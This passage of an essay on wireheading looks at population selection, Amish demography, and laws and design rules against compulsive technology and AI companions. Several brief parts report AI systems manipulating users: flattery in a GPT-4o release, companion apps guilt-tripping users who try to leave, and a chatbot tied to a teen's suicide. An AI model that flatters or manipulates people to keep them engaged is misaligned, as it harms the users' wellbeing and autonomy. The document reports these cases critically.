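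Expanding into space would not end the competition, because a steadily growing population would eventually outgrow the space it could reach. The volume that ships can reach grows at most with the cube of time, so reaching eight times as much space takes at least twice as long. A population that grows by half each generation becomes nearly eight times as large every five generations, however big it already is. Schwitzgebel doesn't think the competition has to be hostile, since evolution often rewards cooperation. He thinks it would still leave people with plenty to strive for, and that a future without it would be unstable, because a single fast-reproducing lineage could restart it.

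Population numbers can change quickly. Suppose that 99 percent of ten billion people adopt a life of pleasure and their numbers halve each generation, while the 1 percent who abstain increase by half each generation. The table gives the results in billions, first if all children live as their parents did, and then if 40 percent of the abstainers' children adopt the life of pleasure.

| Generation | Adopters, no defection | Abstainers, no defection | Adopters, 40% defect | Abstainers, 40% defect |
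|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.90 | 0.10 | 9.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 4.95 | 0.15 | 5.01 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 1.24 | 0.34 | 1.33 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.06 |

Without defection, abstainers are the majority after five generations, or roughly 125 years. The ratio of abstainers to adopters triples each generation, so even if only one person in 10,000 abstained at the start, their descendants would be the majority after nine generations. The total population falls to about 1.1 billion, roughly what it was in the early nineteenth century, then recovers to more than ten billion by the twelfth generation.

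If 40 percent of the abstainers' children defect to the adopters, the abstainers shrink too. Each generation of abstainers has 1.5 times as many children as it has members, but only 60 percent of those children stay, so the next generation is 0.9 times as large. Abstainers never make up more than 40 percent of the population, because some of their children keep joining the adopters. In the long run, both groups shrink by a tenth each generation.

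Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues prove the general rule in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (2022). If nobody joins from outside, a high-fertility group shrinks whenever *p* × *F* is less than 1, where *F* is the number of daughters per woman in the group and *p* is the share of them who stay. In the example, the abstainers' numbers grow only if fewer than a third of their children leave.

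Converts can change this result. If 20 percent of adopters' children became abstainers, they would exactly offset the 40 percent who went the other way, and the population would settle at about three billion, divided equally between the two groups. But movement in both directions may not be enough to prevent decline. In an example from Arenberg and colleagues, high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters on average and low-fertility women have 0.33. A fifth of the first group's children move to the second group and a quarter of the second group's children move to the first, and the whole population shrinks by about 1 percent a generation.

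Even in the table's bad case, the population would take more than fifty generations, well over a thousand years, to fall to a million. *With a Whimper* (Spears and Geruso, 2023) raises the worry that ordinary low birth rates could leave humanity too small to survive a threat that a larger population would withstand. Wireheading could produce the same danger, but people would have many generations to change course.

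### When selection would not help

Selection works against pleasure only when it leads people to have fewer surviving children. If AI ran nurseries for people who spent all day in simulations, those people could have as many children as anyone else, and people who avoided simulations would lose their reproductive advantage.

AI might also keep the adopters alive indefinitely. In the example, 9.9 billion of them would then remain, even if they never had another child. Given room to grow, the abstainers would need twelve generations, or about three hundred years, to outnumber them. The abstainers might not have that room, because the adopters would still own most of the land and energy and could outvote them throughout that time.

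A single authority could stop selection. A world government run by AI might limit everyone to the same number of children, or prevent any group from leaving for another planet. Schwitzgebel thinks that one fast-growing lineage would upset any such arrangement, but a government that could watch everyone might find that lineage while it was still small. Turchin and Denkenberger mention that the arrangement could also end if a global AI wireheaded itself and stopped doing its job. The people who depended on it might die, while those who still knew how to farm would have a better chance of surviving.

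The lineage that expands might also consist of AI systems. If an AI population doubled every year, it would be more than 30 million times as large after one human generation of about 25 years. Schwitzgebel's argument would then hold for the universe as a whole, which would be full of striving and competition, but humans could still be a small population that had settled for pleasure. Whether that would be a grave loss depends partly on whether the machines had lives worth caring about.

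### Have the religious inherited the earth?

High-fertility religious groups offer a test of the selection argument, because many of them also reject parts of modern entertainment. The Amish, a Christian group in North America, travel by horse and buggy and restrict the technology in their homes. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* estimates that they numbered 421,200 in June 2026, up 32 percent since 2017. Their population doubles about every twenty years.

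The Amish grow almost entirely through births. In an interview with Penn State, the demographer Cory Anderson reports that Amish women have 6.1 children on average and that about 85 percent of people born Amish stay. He found only 154 people who had joined from outside in the past 70 or 80 years. By the rule from Arenberg and colleagues, a group with about three daughters per woman and 85 percent retention grows by a factor of about 2.6 per generation. If births stayed the same, nearly two thirds of Amish children would have to leave before the group began to shrink.

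This is good evidence that a community can resist a tempting culture for generations while living in the middle of it. It also counts against claim 4, because the Amish restrict technology as a community, which works as a commitment device. A teenager whose friends have no smartphones misses less by not having one.

But the Amish are unusual. In 2010 the political scientist Eric Kaufmann predicted in *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* that several fast-growing religious groups would become a larger share of the population. *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, checked his predictions and found that most of the groups had fewer children than before and kept fewer of them in the faith. The main exceptions were the Amish and similar Anabaptist groups, and Haredi (ultra-Orthodox) Jews in Israel. St. Marys in Kansas, a traditionalist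 Catholic stronghold, has more than twice the state's birth rate, but its population fell slightly between 2015 and 2020, perhaps because young people left.

American data show why a higher birth rate is often not enough. Arenberg and colleagues report that religious women born in the 1970s had about 20 percent fewer children than those born in the 1940s, and non-religious women's fertility fell by about the same proportion. The share of Americans who called themselves religious fell from 57 percent in 1988 to 43 percent in 2019. In France, secular people have had fewer children than religious people for more than two centuries, yet the country has become mostly secular.

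Schwitzgebel suggests that today's low birth rates may be a temporary lull. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, find little sign of a recovery so far. Worldwide, births per woman have fallen from about five in 1950 to a little above two, and two thirds of people live in countries where the rate is too low to maintain the population without immigration. Where lifetime births per woman have fallen low, they have not recovered. A few decades of data can't rule out a recovery over several centuries, especially while the groups with the most children are still tiny.

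Low birth rates are also poor evidence that people are wireheading, since many people with one child wanted only one. Miller blames novels and games, but birth rates also fell because women gained contraception, education and better-paid work.

Selection might still work through genes even when many children give up their parents' way of life. Rowthorn's *Religion, fertility and genes* (2011) models a population in which religious people have more children and a gene makes people more inclined to be religious. The economist Jason Collins, in *Heritability of religion and fertility*, reports that the gene spread to most of the model's population within 20 generations even when half of the children left the religion, because those who left took the gene with them. A gene that made people less interested in engineered pleasure could spread in the same way. But the model assumes that such a gene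 exists, and 20 generations is about 500 years, while the makers of the pleasure could redesign it many times a year.

The Amish may already be changing in this way. One reader of the forum article cites an estimate that 10 to 15 percent of young Amish people now leave, down from 18 to 24 percent in the past. If those who leave are least suited to Amish life, each generation should be a little more inclined to stay. But fewer may be leaving because the outside world has become less attractive. Selection could also be favouring people who conform rather than people who want many children, and conformists might have smaller families if their neighbours did. In one large Ohio settlement, the average number of children per family has fallen from 5.3 to 4.85 as fewer families farm.

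The Amish also depend on outsiders to leave them alone. They need affordable farmland, and they rely on an exemption that lets their children finish school at about 14. An AI-run economy that bid up land prices could harm them more than any entertainment. An Amish eighteen-year-old who leaves today has to find work, usually with only eight years of schooling. Nobody knows how many young people would stay if leaving meant a life of engineered pleasure with no need for a job.

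## Laws and design rules against engineered compulsion

The Amish agree to ban tempting technology from their homes, and anyone who dislikes the rules can leave. Governments have a harder task because they must restrain companies and users who never agreed to the rules. According to claim 4, they will fail. Most laws against engineered compulsion are too new to judge, and the two that researchers have studied most closely apply only to children.

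### China's limits on gaming

From November 2019, game companies in China had to stop people under 18 from playing for more than 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays, and from playing at all between ten at night and eight in the morning. Since September 2021, the government has allowed them to play only from eight to nine in the evening on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) tested China's 2019 playtime limits with about seven billion hours of play records from Unity, whose software many game developers use. It counted an account as heavy if someone played on it for more than four hours a day, six days a week. Heavy accounts made up 0.77 percent of the total in the eleven weeks before the limits and 0.88 percent in the eleven weeks after. Heavy play rose at least as much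 in several other countries, so the limits probably didn't cause the increase. A further check found no fall around the 2021 limits either.

But the study could hardly have detected a success. The records don't include players' ages, and Tencent, China's largest game company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4 percent of playing time on its games in China in September 2020. If minors also held 6.4 percent of the heavy accounts and all of them had stopped playing heavily, the share of heavy accounts would have fallen from 0.77 to 0.72 percent, a smaller change than the rise that occurred anyway. The researchers had also decided in advance to treat only a twofold change in the odds of heavy play as meaningful. Children's behaviour alone could not have produced a change that large unless children made up about half of the heavy players.

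Zendle and colleagues acknowledge that adults' play could mask an effect on children, but they think it more likely that the policy didn't work. Children can borrow an adult's account, and thousands of small companies may not check ages. Tencent reported that minors' share of playing time had fallen to 0.7 percent by September 2021, but that figure would exclude children playing on adults' accounts. The limits probably reduced children's play on the biggest platforms, but nobody has shown how much of that play moved elsewhere.

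### Australia's minimum age for social media

Since 10 December 2025, large social media platforms in Australia have had to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from having accounts. Children and parents face no penalty. The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports that the share of surveyed children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 percent just before the law took effect to 42.1 percent about three months after. Many children watch without an account, and Anadolu's *Australia sees small drop in youth social media account ownership* (2026) reports that overall use fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 percent.

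*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) followed 408 adolescents and also found that more than 85 percent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months, according to EducationHQ's *Australia's social media age restrictions showing limited early impact*.

Half of the children who still had an account told the regulator that the platform had never asked them to confirm their age. Eighteen percent said it had guessed their age wrongly, and 37 percent had listed themselves as 16 or older. These months were therefore more a test of whether companies would comply with the law than of what happens when children lose access. Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing or offline activities. They used messaging apps and video games more often, but Engadget's *Australia's social media ban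 for under-16s has had limited impact so far* reports no significant change in their use of AI chatbots.

The most encouraging result is that peer pressure may have eased. The share of children who agreed that those without social media were missing out fell from 43.3 to 36.3 percent. American students say they would pay to have everyone leave TikTok together, and a minimum age could commit a whole year group to staying off social media. But the survey had no comparison group, and months of publicity may have changed what children tell researchers without changing how they feel. A third of parents didn't know that their child had used social media in the past month, up from under a quarter before the law.

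The government has since planned tougher enforcement and was reportedly preparing to sue Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube (Stanciuc, *Social media ban*, 2026). In November 2026, the High Court heard a challenge to the law from Reddit and a libertarian group. Reddit's lawyer called the law a "profound restriction on political debate" (AsiaOne, *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court*, 2026).

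In The Straits Times' *Australia defends teen social media ban after study shows most still online*, the minister Andrew Leigh compares the ban to minimum drinking ages, which many teenagers also break. The comparison has merit, because when American states raised the drinking age to 21, fewer young people died on the roads even though many kept drinking.

### Rules for AI companions

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must suggest a break and repeat that it isn't human every three hours. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. An earlier draft would also have required operators to stop chatbots from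 giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, the method that keeps people playing slot machines, but legislators removed that requirement.

New York has required similar reminders for users of all ages since November 2025. In 2026, Washington State legislators passed a stricter bill that targets manipulative ways of keeping minors engaged, such as making them feel guilty for leaving. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

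No published study appears to have measured how any of these laws affects people's use of companions. There is some reason to doubt that the reminders work. CFG cites experiments in which people responded socially to machines they knew weren't human, and the secretary who wanted privacy with ELIZA had watched Joseph Weizenbaum write it. A rule against guilt-tripping looks more promising, because it bans a tactic that has been shown to keep people in the chat.

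China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026 and cover adults as well. The internet regulator's December 2025 draft barred companies from designing a service to replace social contact or make users dependent. It also required an easy way to leave and a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Companies would have to assess users' emotions and dependence, and step in when someone was in distress or seemed addicted. This could help people in trouble, but it requires companies to monitor users' most private conversations, which the state can demand to see. It is too early to know whether the rules have reduced the time people spend with AI companions.

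### Rules about design

Europe's main effort targets feed design. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations broke the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission said TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss and suggested switching off endless scrolling after a while. TikTok rejected the finding. If the Commission confirms it, the fine could reach 6 percent of the company's worldwide turnover. The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to address addictive design more broadly. It planned to propose the act in late 2026, after which the European Parliament and the member states would need to agree on a text.

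The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban protects adults too, but a regulator would struggle to apply it in the case of someone who loses three hours a night to videos, because it would have to show that the techniques impaired the person's decisions and that the harm was significant.

Australia's Parliament passed a wider law on 25 November 2026, the Digital Duty of Care, which covers games and AI chatbots as well as social media. According to Infobae's *Australia aprobó una ley que multará a redes sociales, juegos y chatbots* (2026), companies must write a risk assessment at least once a year and before any major change, and identify features that could lead to addictive behaviour. The regulator can demand to see the assessment within 30 days. Companies must also protect minors from material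 that simulates emotional intimacy and encourages dependence in place of human relationships, according to a law firm that Infobae cites.

Fines can reach 5 percent of global turnover or A$109 million, whichever is greater. In early December the law was still awaiting royal assent, the last formal step, and the duty begins a year after that. An industry representative quoted in Daily Maverick's *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026) calls the law "too vague" for businesses to know how to comply.

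Goel (2026), in *Australia's new digital law could cost Big Tech billions*, reports that users will also be able to choose a feed that shows only accounts they follow. People spent less time on Facebook and Instagram when researchers made a similar change for them, switching them to a chronological feed, but an option in a settings menu will help only people who look for it.

Britain's experience suggests that a general duty may take years to have an effect. Eastern Eye's *Ofcom raises concerns over social media algorithms* reports that the regulator Ofcom found no significant change in the share of children who came across harmful content during the first nine months of Britain's child safety duties.

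### American juries

In the United States, courts have moved faster than Congress. Federal law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so plaintiffs have argued that the products are defectively designed. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury accepted this argument in the case of a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. It found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million, half of it as punishment. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety on its platforms. That case was more about sexual exploitation than compulsive use. Meta and YouTube said they would appeal, so higher courts could still reject the argument about design.

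The $6 million verdict is small for Meta, which takes in that much in roughly 15 minutes. The verdict still matters because thousands of similar claims are waiting, and because trials force companies to hand over internal documents. It is weaker as evidence about harm, because a jury decides whether a product was a substantial cause of one person's troubles, and this plaintiff had other troubles too.

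Chatbot companies face lawsuits as well. The mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2024 after months of intense conversation with a Character.ai chatbot, sued the company and Google. They agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided who was responsible. By then, Character.ai had stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters, apparently in response to the lawsuit.

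### What developers promise

Some AI companies have also written rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a public document on how its models should behave, tells them not to flatter users and to support people's ties with others instead of encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because it does them good and not out of compulsion. The constitution accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. This test is close to considered preference and sets a higher standard than any of the laws.

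Outsiders can check part of this by holding test conversations with a model, as Myra Cheng's team did when it measured flattery. But they cannot see how much weight user approval gets in training, or whether managers reward a team for longer sessions. OpenAI says it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, but nobody outside the company can confirm this. Both documents also concern the model's behaviour, so a company could follow both fully and still send notifications that draw people back. The *Model Spec* already had a rule against sycophancy when OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o.

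Regulators could close some of this gap by demanding training objectives and usage records and giving independent researchers access to them. CFG wants such access built into AI law from the start. It complains that social media companies tell courts the published research is inconclusive while withholding their own data.

### Barring oneself from the casino

Some gamblers choose to bar themselves from a casino for a set period by signing a self-exclusion agreement, which lets staff remove them if they return. In a study published in 2000, Robert Ladouceur and colleagues questioned 220 people who were signing up at a casino in Quebec. Of those who had enrolled before, 30 percent said they had stopped gambling completely during the earlier agreement, while 36 percent had gone back to the casino. The team later followed 161 self-excluders for up to two years and found that their urge to gamble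 weakened. But many dropped out of the study, and some would have improved anyway because people tend to enrol when things are at their worst.

Sarah Nelson and colleagues interviewed 113 people who had banned themselves for life from Missouri's casinos four to ten years earlier. Most had cut down on gambling. But about half of those who tried to get back into the casinos had succeeded, so the researchers concluded that enrolling had helped more than enforcement had.

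Online schemes can be stricter. Since 2020, every licensed online gambling company in Britain has had to join GAMSTOP, which blocks anyone who signs up from all of these companies' sites for at least six months. The person can't cancel early. The woman with the thalamic electrode, whose family always gave in, had no such protection. A determined gambler can still get around GAMSTOP by finding an unlicensed foreign site.

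Self-exclusion is fairly good evidence against the part of claim 4 about individuals. People who know they have a problem will limit their own choices, and many benefit even when they can sometimes get around the limit. But only a minority of problem gamblers ever enrol, usually after losing a lot of money. A person absorbed in a free and pleasant simulation might never suffer a comparable loss that would prompt them to seek limits.

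### What carries over to powerful AI

Almost every rule described here works by threatening a company with penalties. A fine of 5 percent of turnover can't stop someone from downloading a program for free and running it at home. Fines would work better if powerful AI needed so much computing power that only a few firms could supply it, but a government would then depend on those firms for much else and might hesitate to punish them.

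Lists of forbidden features would also go out of date quickly. If a law banned endless scrolling and a company trained an AI to hold people's attention without it, the training would favour whatever else worked, including methods nobody had thought to ban. A regulator could instead set targets for results, such as a limit on the share of users who, a month later, regret the time they spent on a product. But a product that changed what people wanted would easily meet that target, because its users would be less likely to regret the time.

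Products can also change faster than courts can respond. K.G.M. was six when she started watching YouTube and twenty when the jury reached its verdict. If powerful AI redesigned a product every week, the product could go through about 700 versions in that time.

AI could help regulators too. Researchers have already used a model to test how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye, and a regulator with better AI could run a million of these tests a night. Australia's new law lets officials use fake accounts to investigate platforms. The industry objects that this threatens privacy. That worry is more serious if the regulator can also read real users' conversations.

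The largest gap in these rules is that most protect minors, while the worry about wireheading mainly concerns consenting adults. Khraishi and colleagues want tailored video controlled like addictive substances, but alcohol laws let adults drink. CFG adds that safeguards for fixed groups, such as children or people with a diagnosis, miss people made vulnerable by their circumstances. For example, such safeguards would not cover a 45-year-old man whose wife has just died.

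### Adults who consent

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrain an adult only to prevent harm to others, not for the adult's own good. Adults usually know more about their lives than officials do, and officials who were sure what a good life looks like have been badly wrong. Robert Heath thought he was helping patient B-19 by trying to make him heterosexual. Someone who wants to ban AI companions may likewise be mistaking an unfamiliar life for a bad one, and a ban based on that mistake would harm the housebound widow.

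Mill made exceptions that bear on wireheading. He would let a bystander stop someone from stepping onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn them, because nobody wants to fall into the river. He would also refuse to enforce a contract to sell oneself into slavery, because it uses freedom to give up freedom. The bridge example supports warnings and some limits on products that people use more than they want to, as did the phone users who set their own daily limits. The slavery example supports forbidding any engineered state that people can never leave. Neither example justifies stopping an informed adult who wants to spend every day in bliss and could leave at any time.

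Harm to others is another argument for restricting experience machines, since each person who enters one gives those left outside more reason to follow. Young children have some claim on a parent who wants to enter. Friends have a weaker claim, since few people think the law should stop a man from moving to New Zealand because his friends will miss him.

A milder approach is to choose rules that help people who make mistakes but place little burden on everyone else. Colin Camerer and colleagues called this "asymmetric paternalism" in 2003. An example would be a default limit of two hours a day that anyone can lift. This would greatly help people who drift into longer use, but not those who have deliberately chosen it.

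### Exits, sober decisions and earlier instructions

One protection that leaves the choice with the person is a trial period with a guaranteed exit. Someone could enter an engineered life for three months and come out automatically, with their home and money intact. They would then live outside for at least three months before deciding whether to go back. In Nozick's thought experiment, customers had at most ten hours outside between stays. Ordinary life will probably seem dull to anyone who has just left bliss, and a decision made within ten hours would reflect little except that shock.

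This could fail even if every exit worked. Suppose that 5 percent of the people outside enter each year and 20 percent of those inside leave for good. The share of people inside settles at 5 ÷ (5 + 20), or 20 percent. If only 1 percent leave each year, the share settles at 5 ÷ (5 + 1), or 83 percent. These rates are invented, but they show that a right to leave does little unless people use it. People will use it less as their friends go in and their skills lapse. A company that sells the experience could also offer people who leave a discount to return.

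Society could also require people to be outside an engineered state when they decide about it, much as a will may be invalid if the person was too drunk to understand it. Someone who wanted to renew an engineered life might first have to spend a month without it. A craving might pass by then, but the month outside isn't neutral. A lonely man in constant pain will judge bliss differently from a healthy woman with a large family, and someone in withdrawal will judge it differently from both. Whoever decides which state counts as sober may therefore determine what people choose. If everyone in a society had engineered moods, nobody would be outside to make the judgment.

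People could instead bind an assistant to instructions they gave earlier. This has a precedent in psychiatry, where some people with bipolar disorder sign a statement while they are well, asking for treatment during a manic episode even if they refuse it at the time. An assistant could follow such a statement every day, for instance by ending a simulation at six o'clock so that its user can eat with her children.

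The hard case is a user who has changed and is happy. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a real woman with dementia who seemed to enjoy every day. He imagined that she had signed a document years before, refusing life-saving treatment if she ever developed dementia. Dworkin thought doctors should obey it because it expressed her view of her life as a whole. Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied that this would let a contented woman die because of the opinions of someone who could not have known what the condition would be like. A contented wirehead raises the same dispute with less at stake, since the assistant could bring her out of that state for a few months and ask her again.

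Bound assistants could also fail for more ordinary reasons. A woman who forbids video feeds in 2027 will not have mentioned whatever replaces them in 2035, so her assistant would have to guess whether to block it. She could also open a rival's assistant in seconds, as a gambler barred from one casino can drive to the next. A register shared by all companies, like GAMSTOP, would make that harder, but it would also list everyone who feared losing control, and many advertisers would want that information.
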